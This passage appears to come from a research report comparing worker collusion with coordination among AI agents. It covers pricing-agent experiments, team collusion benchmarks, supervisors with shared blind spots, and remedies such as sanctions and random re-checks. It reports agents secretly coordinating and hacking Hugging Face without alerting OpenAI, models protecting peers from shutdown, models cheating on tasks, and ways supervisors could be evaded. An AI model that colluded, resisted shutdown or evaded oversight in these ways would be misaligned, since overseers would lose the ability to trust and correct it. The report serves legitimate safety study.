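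The Rajasthan figures are also concentrated, with two places, Pochhina and Myajlar, accounting for just over half of Jaisalmer's duplicates. An organised group could have produced the duplicates, or many mates could have obtained the same cloned app and used it independently, much as warehouse workers use a trick they read about online. Investigators could learn more by tracing who distributed the app and who ended up with the wages.

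## Experiments on coordination among AI agents

Attendance records and test scores often couldn't show whether people had acted together. Experiments on AI agents can provide better evidence, because researchers can repeat the same situation many times, read the notes an agent writes before it acts, and restart a run from any point after changing one thing. Most of these experiments simulate a market in which agents set prices or quantities for competing firms.

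In such a market, an agent that keeps prices high earns more for its own firm at customers' expense, whereas drivers who log off together act against the interests of the company whose rules they work under. The market experiments can therefore show whether AI agents coordinate without being told to, but not whether they would coordinate against a supervisor.

### How prices can rise without a message

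In the best-known early experiment, published in 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn in each situation, tries some prices at random, and gradually settles on those with the highest estimates. Although the programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, they learned to charge more than competing firms normally would.

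Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later used the same market to test language models. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. If each firm chooses the best reply to the other's price in a single round, both charge about 1.47, which economists treat as the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The table gives the sales and profits calculated from the formula.

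| Prices | First firm's sales | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 36 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 62 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The firms face the same problem as the two couriers who turn down badly paid orders. By the couriers' formula, the threat of returning to the competitive price can sustain the monopoly price if the firms weight the next round at least about 0.4 times as much as the current one.

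The firms can coordinate without messages because each sees what the other charged. If a program cuts its price and its rival then does the same, the first program's profit falls, and it lowers its estimate of what a price cut will earn. After many such episodes, both programs may keep their prices high. Calvano and his colleagues found that their programs responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raised them again.

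Other economists doubt that this makes Q-learning a practical danger, because such programs need long training and competitors can easily exploit them. *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market* (Koirala and Laine, 2024) reviews several objections, including Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin's argument that programs may charge high prices simply because they stop experimenting too soon. A program that has never properly tested a lower price can't learn that it would be more profitable. Its high prices would hurt customers just as much as collusive ones, but they wouldn't depend on a threat of punishment.

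### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without special training. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4, which had performed best of the models they tested as monopolists, and collected their main data in December 2023 and January 2024. In each of 300 rounds, an agent was given its costs, the results of up to 100 previous rounds and its own notes from the last round. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was also a program.

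The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different strategies. One also warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while the other suggested risky or aggressive experiments and said that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation.

In 21 runs of each version, both instructions led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 rounds. The warning about profitability led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked, agents with this instruction also answered that a lower price sells more, so the wording seems to have changed the agents' focus rather than their knowledge.

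The agents' notes offer a possible explanation. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of those came from agents with the profitability instruction. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of completed runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 such tests, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Each effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which may itself have affected the price.

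There is less evidence that the agents punished each other. When a rival's price fell by 0.10, an agent with the profitability instruction lowered its next price by only about 0.01 on average. If the rival stayed at the lower price, this response would grow to about 0.02, which is too little to make undercutting unprofitable. In the market above, a firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would earn about 39 a round even after this response, up from 33.7 before the cut. The agents may react more strongly to a large, sudden cut, which an average over mostly ordinary rounds would not reveal. But they may also have kept prices high because they expected undercutting to set off a price war that their rivals would never have started.

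Fish and colleagues report that their GPT-4 results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2. The results also hold when demand is noisy, when one firm's product is more popular, and when the two firms use different pricing agents. A seller could easily be unaware of the problem. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

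### A weaker result and three remedies

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the profitability instruction, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of the 21 runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the undercutting instruction, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

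Garra's agents reacted more strongly to a rival's last price under the undercutting instruction, whereas GPT-4 had done so under the profitability instruction. This difference makes it harder to attribute the higher prices to tougher punishment.

Garra then tried three ways of lowering prices. The first was a written warning that the market was being monitored. The second was a penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents saw their profits shrink, but nobody told them why. The third was a new seller that chose its prices at random around the old competitive level. The table shows the average price on a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. Each figure is based on seven runs.

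| Condition | Profitability instruction | Undercutting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Written warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| New seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The new seller lowered prices most, even relative to a competitive benchmark that Garra recalculated to include that seller. But an extra competitor lowers prices in any market, so the result does not show that the new seller broke up coordination. The hidden penalty worked almost as well as one could hope, though it relied on a regulator that knew the exact competitive price, which real regulators have to estimate. Seven runs are also too few to be sure of the ranking.

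### Rival platforms and their drivers

Koirala and Laine simulated a ride-hailing market, which is closer to the setting where human drivers log off together, but here the possible colluders were the platforms. Two learning programs set passengers' fares and drivers' pay for rival companies. Both learned through proximal policy optimization, a widely used method that changes a program's behaviour in small steps towards whatever has earned more. Each program could see how drivers and passengers were distributed, but not what its rival charged or paid.

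The researchers varied how quickly drivers could move between the platforms. When drivers could switch freely, the platforms competed for them, pay rose towards the fare, and the platforms' profits almost disappeared. When only a small share of drivers could switch at each step, pay fell towards 5 per mile, which just covered fuel, and the platforms kept large profits. The learning method and its settings were the same in both cases.

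The low pay that Koirala and Laine call collusion has a simpler explanation. If drivers are slow to leave, a platform loses few of them by cutting pay and attracts few by raising it. Each platform then has its own reason to pay little, whatever the other does. Distinguishing this from collusion would require making one platform raise its pay and seeing whether the other retaliated, which the researchers did not do. They also simulated only two locations, and stress that they are not accusing any real company.

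### Sellers who can talk

The agents in these markets could communicate only through their actions. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let three sellers send each other short messages. The sellers offered identical goods that cost 10 to supply, and in each of ten rounds the seller with the lowest price won. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more.

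With basic instructions to maximise total profit, one of five runs was collusive. When the instructions also told sellers to value long-term returns, none of the five was. Adding a patient, reward-seeking personality raised the count to three of five. Huang and colleagues suggest that personality affects the risk, but five runs per condition are too few to establish this. If the personality had no effect, all three collusive runs in the last two conditions would still fall in the same condition by chance about one time in six.

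In another of their experiments, agents could exchange favours. Three agents, A, B and C, each had a ten-hour computing job in two stages, but only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage, always to help C. C often returned the favour, and in one case described this as strengthening "a powerful alliance". If A and C kept helping each other, they used up all 20 cheap hours and B could not finish.

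When each favour cost $80, A and C cooperated only briefly, because once A's second stage was done, it had no reason to pay for C's. Human side contracts also fail when one party has already received what it wanted. The queue's rules made an alliance profitable, though, so the experiment shows that agents can find one under those conditions, but not how often they would look for one elsewhere.

### A written ban compared with fines

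Firms can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) found that language models acting as firms did this when choosing how much of two goods to produce. When each firm could make a different good more cheaply, each came to dominate the market for that good, although the agents could not talk to each other.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares three conditions in this market. In one, agents simply maximised profit, and in another, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program checked the public market data each round and applied a published set of sanctions. A first violation brought a warning. Later ones brought fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and then suspension for several rounds. Firms could also earn credits for returning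 to competitive behaviour.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. They rated each run from 0 to 4 on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each good's supply became, compared with a competitive market.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
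| Runs with the most severe rating | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The ban had almost no effect overall, and the average rating for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The sanctions reduced the rating for all six pairs. The logic is the same as for paying a supervisor to report honestly. If collusion earns a firm an extra $100 and the program detects it 20% of the time, the sanction must be at least $500 to remove the expected gain.

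However, the sanctions depended on the same kinds of measurements the researchers used to judge success. An agent could game these metrics and avoid fines by making more of its second good without giving customers a much better deal. Total profit fell by only about 16%, and the fines themselves may account for part of that drop. The agents also received a notice each round about their status and how to improve it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the information.

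The supervisor in this experiment was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, so there was no way to reward it for leniency. The results therefore support sanctions against collusion among agents, but they don't show whether an AI supervisor would side with the agents it watches.

### Collusion within a team

Agents that work for the same principal resemble a monitored workforce more closely. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured collusion in teams of agents that shared a task, such as scheduling hospital patients, assigning software jobs or arranging meetings. The agents discussed a plan before acting.

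Because the tasks have exact scores, the researchers could calculate each agent's "regret", or how many more points it could have earned by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. They compared the average regret of two suspected colluders with that of the rest of the team. For example, if the pair missed out on one point each and the others missed out on four each, the pair had an advantage of three. Separately, a language model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

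In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, giving two agents a private channel and comparing the results with those of a team that had only a public one. With ordinary cooperative instructions, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which the researchers call "unprompted collusion". But if the channel had no effect and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would still rise in at least 11 of them about a third of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The rating of the messages rose by a point or more in only two models.

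The researchers' example of an unprompted private message also looks like ordinary teamwork. In it, one agent claims a job that suits its skills, suggests another for its partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. A private channel also gives the pair more chances to communicate, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this extra communication from the effect of secrecy.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and so did the rating of the messages. By chance, the advantage would rise in 15 or more models only about one time in a hundred. This shows that most of the models can favour a partner when told to, but not that they would do so without being told.

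What the agents wrote often did not match what they did. Some made plans to collude and then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In other runs, a pair of agents gained an advantage even though their messages looked innocent. A supervisor that reads only messages would accuse some harmless agents and miss some harmful ones, so the researchers recommend checking actions as well.

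An agent's position also mattered. In the hospital task, one agent distributed scarce supplies. Colluding pairs that included this agent usually achieved their aims, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. The supply agent had power over other agents' results, much as a manager who can edit attendance records has power over workers' results.

These teams had a common principal but no supervisor with its own interests. Most consisted of copies of a single model. The researchers also knew in advance which agents might collude, whereas someone monitoring a real system would have to find that out.

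### Mistakes that models share

A supervising model can fail without colluding if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it watches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on standard tests and on screening job applicants. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

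Models from the same company or with a similar design shared more mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also tended to share mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Newer models may differ from those Kim and colleagues tested, so the exact figure could be out of date.

To see why this matters for supervision, suppose an agent makes 100 serious mistakes and its supervisor misses 10% of them, whatever their cause, so 10 go unnoticed. Now suppose instead that 60 of the mistakes come from a false belief that both models hold. The supervisor misses all 60, plus 10% of the other 40, so 64 go unnoticed. Tests that use other kinds of mistakes would still suggest that the supervisor misses only 10%.

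Neither model in this example has made a deal or gained anything. Rewarding the supervisor for honest reports would not help, because it already reports every problem it detects. A clean record from two models that agree could therefore mean good work, collusion or a shared blind spot.

Using different models may reduce shared mistakes, but it did not prevent agents from coordinating to divide a market in *Institutional AI*. Without rules, mixed pairs had average collusion ratings between 2.93 and 3.60, compared with 2.80 to 3.20 for pairs of the same model.

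### The record outside planned experiments

As of December 2026, there is very little public evidence of AI agents colluding in everyday use. Fish and colleagues mention the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing, but adoption alone does not show that any of these systems coordinates with a competitor's.

The best-known evidence from a real market concerns older pricing software. Koirala and Laine cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by almost 28% where two competing stations had both adopted algorithmic pricing. That fits what Calvano and his colleagues saw in simulation, but price data alone can't show how the software arrived at higher margins.

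The clearest documented case of AI agents coordinating against their developer's rules came from OpenAI's own testing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment. One agent noted that its peers were doing it and concluded, "We should continue."

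This episode is more informative than the market experiments in one respect, because nobody had set it up to study collusion. The agents broke the rules of the organisation they worked for, rather than playing rival firms. Out of roughly 1,200 agents, investigators found only a handful that had considered alerting OpenAI to the coordination, and none that did.

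## Which lessons from workers carry over to AI agents

The agents in OpenAI's tests did not report one another, even though they had no wages to protect and no coworkers to face the next day. Pay and personal ties hold most groups of colluding workers together, so coordination among AI agents needs a different explanation. The table compares people and AI agents on the six conditions that economic theory links to collusion.

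| Condition | Among workers | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gain | Higher pay or less tiring work | A shared aim, if training or instructions supply one |
| A way to coordinate | A forum, a car park, a landing time | Messages, or copies of one model choosing alike |
| Mutual observation | Seeing how fast the neighbours work | Whatever prices, logs or messages the agents can read |
| Punishment of defectors | Ridicule, a punch, an end to favours | Possible if agents can recognise and affect one another |
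| Repeated contact | Months or years in the same place | Depends on memory and on who assigns the work |
| A supervisor with something to gain | Money, favours, a quiet life | No wage, but perhaps the same dispositions as the agent |

### Shared gains and shared aims

Drivers who log off together hope for a higher fare, and fruit pickers who all slow down earn the same for less effort. An AI agent doesn't get tired or need to earn a living, so it gains from coordinating only if that serves an aim, which must have come from its training or instructions. The simulated sellers that kept prices high, for example, had instructions to put profit first.

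Principals can write instructions that leave AI agents little to gain from one another, a kind of control that employers lack over workers. They have less control over aims that training instilled by accident. When drivers log off together to trigger surge pricing, a ride-hailing company can discourage them by no longer passing the surge on to them, but no change in pay would stop two AI systems from colluding if they already pursue the same outcome.

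A common interest doesn't guarantee that AI agents will cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes GovSim, a 2024 test in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource only 54% of the time, though newer models may do better.

### Coordinating without contact

Workers need a signal to act together, such as the landing times at Reagan National Airport, but copies of one AI model may not. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains the argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself can expect the other to choose as it does, and may cooperate for that reason. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality."

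Suppose the two couriers who turn down badly paid orders are copies of one program and will meet only once. As before, each earns €120 if both hold out, €80 if both accept everything, and €180 for accepting orders alone. Say that holding out alone earns €40. If q is the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, the expected earnings are

- 120q + 40(1 − q) for holding out;
- 80q + 180(1 − q) for accepting.

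Holding out is better once q exceeds 7/9, or about 78%. Human couriers could keep their agreement only if they expected later evenings, but for two copies with the same information, q might exceed 7/9 even if they meet only once.

Decision theorists disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Those who reject it point out that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that accepting orders earns more whatever the other does. But copies can also choose alike without reasoning about each other, because the same training produced the same response. If that response is to accept every order, their similarity prevents collusion.

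The closest human case is the "collective guile" behind the slow-downs at the food distribution centre that Gent studied. Such cases are hard to investigate because there may be no message to find. Identical behaviour is even weaker evidence of an agreement among copies of a model than it was among drivers or teachers.

### What agents can see and remember

Most workers' jobs let them observe their colleagues and meet them again. The men at Hawthorne shared a room, and the fruit pickers lived on the farm.

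AI developers can decide in advance whether agents will have much of what lets workers collude. An agent can see another's work only if the system gives it access, and it can return a favour only if something keeps a record of it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that a call to a language model often keeps nothing from earlier calls unless developers add a memory, which usually sits in the surrounding software. Unlike an employer, who cannot make workers forget each other, a developer can delete that memory or keep each agent's separate.

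The same restrictions can make agents less useful. Agents that can't see each other's work may duplicate it, and agents without memory may repeat old mistakes. Developers who want agents to finish long projects together therefore have good reasons to give them shared records, which may recreate the conditions for collusion.

Punishment may matter less than theory suggests. Researchers seldom found drivers punishing those who stayed online, and the GPT-4 sellers barely responded to a rival's price cut, yet both groups coordinated to some extent. A supervisor that looked only for retaliation could miss such coordination.

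### A supervisor without a wage

In Tirole's workshop, the engineer hides faulty pieces in return for favours. A supervising AI model has no salary and nothing to spend a bribe on, but it may be lenient for other reasons. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models used as judges give higher scores to models that make the same mistakes they do. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that eight leading models acted to protect another model from being shut down without being told to, and did so more strongly when the other model had been cooperative.

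Neither result involves a bargain. The standard remedy for human supervisors is to reward honest reports with more than any likely bribe, but here there would be no bribe to outbid.

The score that shapes a model during training is its closest equivalent to a wage. If a supervising model scored well whenever the agent's work appeared to succeed, training could teach the supervisor to approve bad work. Idowu and colleagues propose overseers with no stake in the reward the other agents pursue, which resembles paying Gujarat's auditors from a central fund.

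People also help supervise AI agents, and the evidence about workers applies directly to them. An employee who can dismiss an automatic warning has deadlines, colleagues and a career to consider. Even an accurate AI supervisor would achieve no more than the nurses' time stamps did in Udaipur if the people receiving its reports kept excusing the problems it found.

### Can many different systems keep one another honest?

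People disagree about whether adding more AI supervisors makes collusion harder. A common objection to using very capable AI systems to check one another is that they would collude to deceive people. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, replied that collusion becomes harder as the systems grow more numerous and differ more in knowledge, situation and role.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay based on the same report, Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it:

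| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that disrupt it |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can spoil it |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Free communication | Communication through limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe |
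| Everyone knows the circumstances | The actors lack shared knowledge of them |

Drexler adds that designers already have practical reasons to choose most of the conditions on the right. Several competing systems produce better proposals than one, and varied critics catch more errors. Drexler claims that people can build arrangements in which collusion fails, and rejects only the view that advanced systems will inevitably collude.

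Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, takes the opposite view in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He imagines 20 superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) with different goals. He argues that they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about how such systems work and so can't join their agreements.

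Yudkowsky also thinks that setting different AIs against one another stops working once they can reason about each other's code. Suppose one system has to check another's designs, and the two have no goals in common. The designer could commit to sharing the gains if the checker approved. If the checker could verify that commitment, it would have a reason to approve.

Side contracts among people can fail because someone breaks a promise or misstates what they want. AI agents that could inspect each other's reasoning would have neither problem, so their side contracts could be more reliable than any that workers make.

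*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* supports Yudkowsky's side with an analogy. The police question three suspects separately, and only two of them know each other. Those two can each guess what the other will say and give matching alibis, so the third suspect's story looks like a lie. They can do this without having planned to harm the third. People trying to deal with a group of superintelligences would be in the third suspect's position.

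Much of the human evidence is consistent with Drexler's view of ordinary cases. Pickers stopped holding back where they couldn't see each other, workers on large forums rarely acted together, and auditors who worked at separate plants showed no sign of inflating their readings together. But workers can't inspect each other's thinking to verify their intentions. They have to rely on trust, habit and outward signs, so these studies can't test Yudkowsky's prediction.

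The existing experiments on AI agents don't settle the matter either. Mixed pairs of models divided a market about as readily as pairs of the same model, so using different models is not enough by itself to prevent collusion. But those experiments involved only two agents, and Drexler relies on many. One of Drexler's conditions is that agents make single decisions without a history. Today's agents no longer fit that condition very well, because they repeatedly plan, act and observe the result.

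How much it helps to have several AI supervisors depends on whether they choose independently. Suppose that a fault stays hidden only if ten supervisors all keep silent, and each would do so 80% of the time. If they choose independently, all ten keep silent in about 11% of cases. If they are copies that always choose alike, all ten keep silent in 80% of cases, the same as for one supervisor. Ten products with different names may be much closer to copies than they seem if their makers trained them on similar data.

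### Five remedies from human institutions

Idowu and colleagues group the measures people use against collusion into five kinds and propose a version of each for AI agents. Their examples come mainly from cartels and public purchasing.

| Remedy | Human example | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion | Lower rewards, fewer tools or exclusion |
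| Leniency for those who report | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity for the first agent to report, or agents whose task is to find collusion |
| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators search bids and prices for unusual patterns | Full logs, overseers, and random audits that run an episode again |
| Market design | Sealed bids hide each firm's offer from its rivals | Limited or delayed information, changing partners, a mix of models |
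| Governance | Agencies rotate staff so that they don't grow too close to the firms they regulate | Separate oversight teams, gradual deployment, and a shutdown that people control |

The mapping is a set of proposals that Idowu and colleagues did not test together, though they cite some experiments on single measures. In one, Chica and colleagues (2024) simulated competing platforms whose pricing programs learned to collude. A penalty for charging more than the market average reduced the collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it.

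That result supports a different kind of sanction from the truck makers' fine, which is meant to make managers afraid of being fined again. The penalty in the simulation was part of the formula the programs used to learn, so it changed how they set prices without relying on fear. An AI agent that is already trained receives a warning about a penalty only as text, which may not change its behaviour at all.

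Leniency works by making each colluder doubt the other. Suppose each of two firms expects another €30 million from a cartel, with a 20% chance that the authorities discover it and fine each firm €100 million. If both stay silent, each expects to gain €10 million on average. If one confesses first, it pays no fine, its partner pays the full €100 million, and neither earns anything more from the cartel. A firm therefore does better to confess if it sees more than about a 9% chance that its partner will.

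Two copies of a model might have little reason to doubt each other, since each may expect the other to do what it does. The similarity could also help the principal, because if a model is disposed to report collusion, every copy would be too. Training agents to report problems may therefore do more than promising them immunity. But as Idowu and colleagues point out, an agent may take part in a collusive pattern without representing it as collusion anywhere, and so have nothing to confess. Rewards for reporting could also encourage false accusations.

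### Four difficulties

Idowu and colleagues name several obstacles to using these remedies on AI agents. Four recur across their proposals, and most of the four have a counterpart among human workers.

Attribution means tracing a collusive result to whoever or whatever caused it. With AI agents, the cause may lie in the training data, the instructions, or the way several agents interact, and it's possible that no single agent planned the result. Attribution can be hard with people too. Jacob and Levitt could estimate how many Chicago classrooms had falsified scores, but they couldn't always tell whether a teacher or a principal had changed the answers. Investigators of AI agents have an advantage because they can rerun an episode with one agent replaced or one communication channel closed. But identifying the component that made a difference doesn't determine which company or person should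 be held responsible.

It is hard to apply a penalty or a bad reputation to the right AI agent, because a developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly and restart it under a new name at almost no cost. Gojek's drivers did something similar when they rented accounts from other people, and the company responded with face checks. *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats identification as a legal problem as well, since courts can't hold an AI agent or its owner liable without knowing which agent acted. Within a single company, copying also helps oversight, because if re-checks expose a fault in one copy, the developer can correct or withdraw them all, whereas an environmental regulator that catches one dishonest auditor learns much less about the others.

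Telling cooperation from collusion is the hardest of the four difficulties to resolve. The phone assemblers in Bernstein's factory hid better working methods from their managers, and Jakarta's drivers formed close groups mainly to help each other. Similarly, two AI agents may divide up a job to avoid duplicating work or to favour each other.

Adding critics makes this worse. If each of ten independent critics wrongly objects to 5% of honest work, about 40% of honest work will get at least one objection. Someone then has to decide which objections to ignore, which restores the discretion that Udaipur's officials used to excuse absent nurses. A supervisor will do better by looking for harm to the principal, such as a false report or an unfinished job, than by treating all coordination as suspect.

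The last difficulty is that those being supervised adapt. In India, officials first had to deal with irrelevant photographs and later with a suspected copy of the attendance app. Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents can change their strategies within hours, much faster than the people who write rules for them. Training adds a further risk because, Yudkowsky argues, training a system against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect.

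Some checks are harder to evade than others. A search for duplicate photographs stops being useful once people learn to take new ones. But if a pollution auditor expects an independent team to repeat the measurement, the only reliable way to match that team's result is to measure properly. This is a reason to test whether an agent's program works rather than search its messages for suspicious words.

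### Remedies that rely on fear of loss

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains why ordinary penalties may not deter AI agents. By default, they don't value money or freedom, and they may be insensitive to a bad reputation. Giving them such interests could backfire, because an agent that valued its own money might put it before the principal's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. The law review version (Kolt 2026) also expresses doubt that monitoring will work well on agents that operate at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret.

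Two recent experiments partly support these doubts. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most agents sanctioned for a crime committed another. The median time to the next crime was one in-game hour. But 54 of the 57 sanctions went to one agent, Anchor, whose profile included an instruction to create conflict. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict, not as a setback. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can outweigh a sanction, but it is much weaker evidence about agents with ordinary instructions.

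*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether telling models that a human auditor reviews every file change would stop them from cheating on tasks. Cheating fell overall, but by less than the preregistered threshold, and mostly in GPT-5.6. The notice had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen, although they had been the most likely to cite deterrence as their reason for refusing to cheat in an earlier part of the study. In an additional test, the notice had the largest effect on Kimi K3, whose cheating rate fell from 95% to 43%.

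A warning can clearly change some models' behaviour, but not necessarily because they fear a penalty. The notice may also have made clear that the principal wanted honest work. Asking a model what it would do can't replace testing it, because the models' answers to hypothetical questions did not predict their behaviour.

Some researchers are more optimistic about incentives. *How to Count AIs* answers the objection that AI agents feel no fear or pain by noting that they are goal-oriented, meaning that they behave in ways that tend to bring about particular results. On this view, a penalty that blocked those results might influence an agent that felt nothing. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple economic model to argue that even a misaligned superintelligence might hold back from taking everything. One reason is similar to why a ruler who expects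 to collect taxes for many years leaves the subjects enough to remain productive. But the model assumes an AI that wants to acquire wealth, so the argument doesn't cover systems with other aims.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* says that most deployed systems lack lasting preferences about themselves, and warns that creating such preferences could lead a system to hide its defects to keep its authority. The peer-preservation experiments complicate the first claim, because the models also acted to protect themselves. But the experiments strengthen the warning, because threatening to shut down a system that already resists shutdown may give it another reason to conceal what it does.

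Fear of loss can still influence the people who build and run AI agents. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* argues that convicting a company threatens its shareholders' money and its officers' careers. *Guardrails Between Agents* concludes that courts, contracts and liability can still be used against the owners of agents. In another of its studies, an operator did the cheating rather than an agent. However, if a company pays only for the failures that others discover, its employees gain from not discovering failures themselves.

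### Remedies that rely on structure

Other remedies change who checks whom, what each party can see, or how often someone repeats a measurement. These don't require an agent to be afraid. The audit reform in Gujarat combined them with remedies that do, and some of its parts would transfer to AI agents better than others.

Random assignment stopped the plants from choosing their auditors. An AI developer can likewise prevent an agent, or the team that profits from its output, from choosing the supervising model. Random assignment can also make repeat meetings between an agent and a supervisor rare, but only if the pool of supervisors is large. Suppose that after each task there is a 99% chance of another, and that the developer draws the supervisor for each task at random from 20 systems with separate memories. The agent then has an 83% chance of meeting the same supervisor again, which is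 above the 60% that sustained the couriers' agreement. With 200 supervisors, the chance falls to 33%.

This calculation assumes that the supervisors differ. A new copy of the same model doesn't share the old copy's memories, but it has the same dispositions and blind spots. Rotating human inspectors breaks up friendships, but a rotation of AI supervisors must also include different models, people or ordinary programs to address this similarity.

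For an AI supervisor, the counterpart to the higher fees in Gujarat is the means to check properly, such as enough computing time and direct access to the finished work. Even an honest supervisor can at best repeat what the agent reported if it sees only the agent's own summary.

Re-checks carry over well to AI agents because they provide information even when they deter nobody. Suppose a supervisor hides every failure it sees, and a reliable second check covers a random 10% of its cases. On average, the second check exposes the supervisor at the tenth failure, and the chance that it misses 50 failures in a row is about 0.5%. Once the supervisor is exposed, the developer can withdraw it and review its earlier reports. Random re-checks would be too slow where one undetected failure could cause great harm, so every such case needs a second check before the agent acts.

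Of the reform's parts, the accuracy bonus transfers least well to a finished model. During training, a score based on how closely the supervisor's reports match independent checks might be a useful equivalent. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* suggests building supervision of AI agents into their environment rather than stating it in their instructions. An agent with no access to the record of its work can't change that record, whatever its aims.

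Not every principal can apply such measures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs all the agents and can decide their assignments, memory and logs. In the second, several organisations share a system under agreed rules, so none can impose a measure on the others' agents. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no authority governs them all. The human experiments support structural remedies mainly for the first setting, because the Gujarat regulator could change the rules for every audit in the experiment.

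### Whether workers are the right comparison

Comparing AI agents to workers may mislead because many workers collude in response to low pay or unfair measurement. Better conditions may therefore reduce their collusion more than closer supervision would, but an AI agent has no wage to raise.

This objection applies strongly to log-offs, output norms and small favours between colleagues, but much less to officials who excuse absences, staff who alter test scores or auditors who invent readings. Some of these officials, staff and auditors were under pressure or underpaid, but protest against unfair supervision doesn't explain why they falsified records that others relied on. Their cases are also closer to the main concern about AI supervisors, which is that they will report bad work to people as acceptable.

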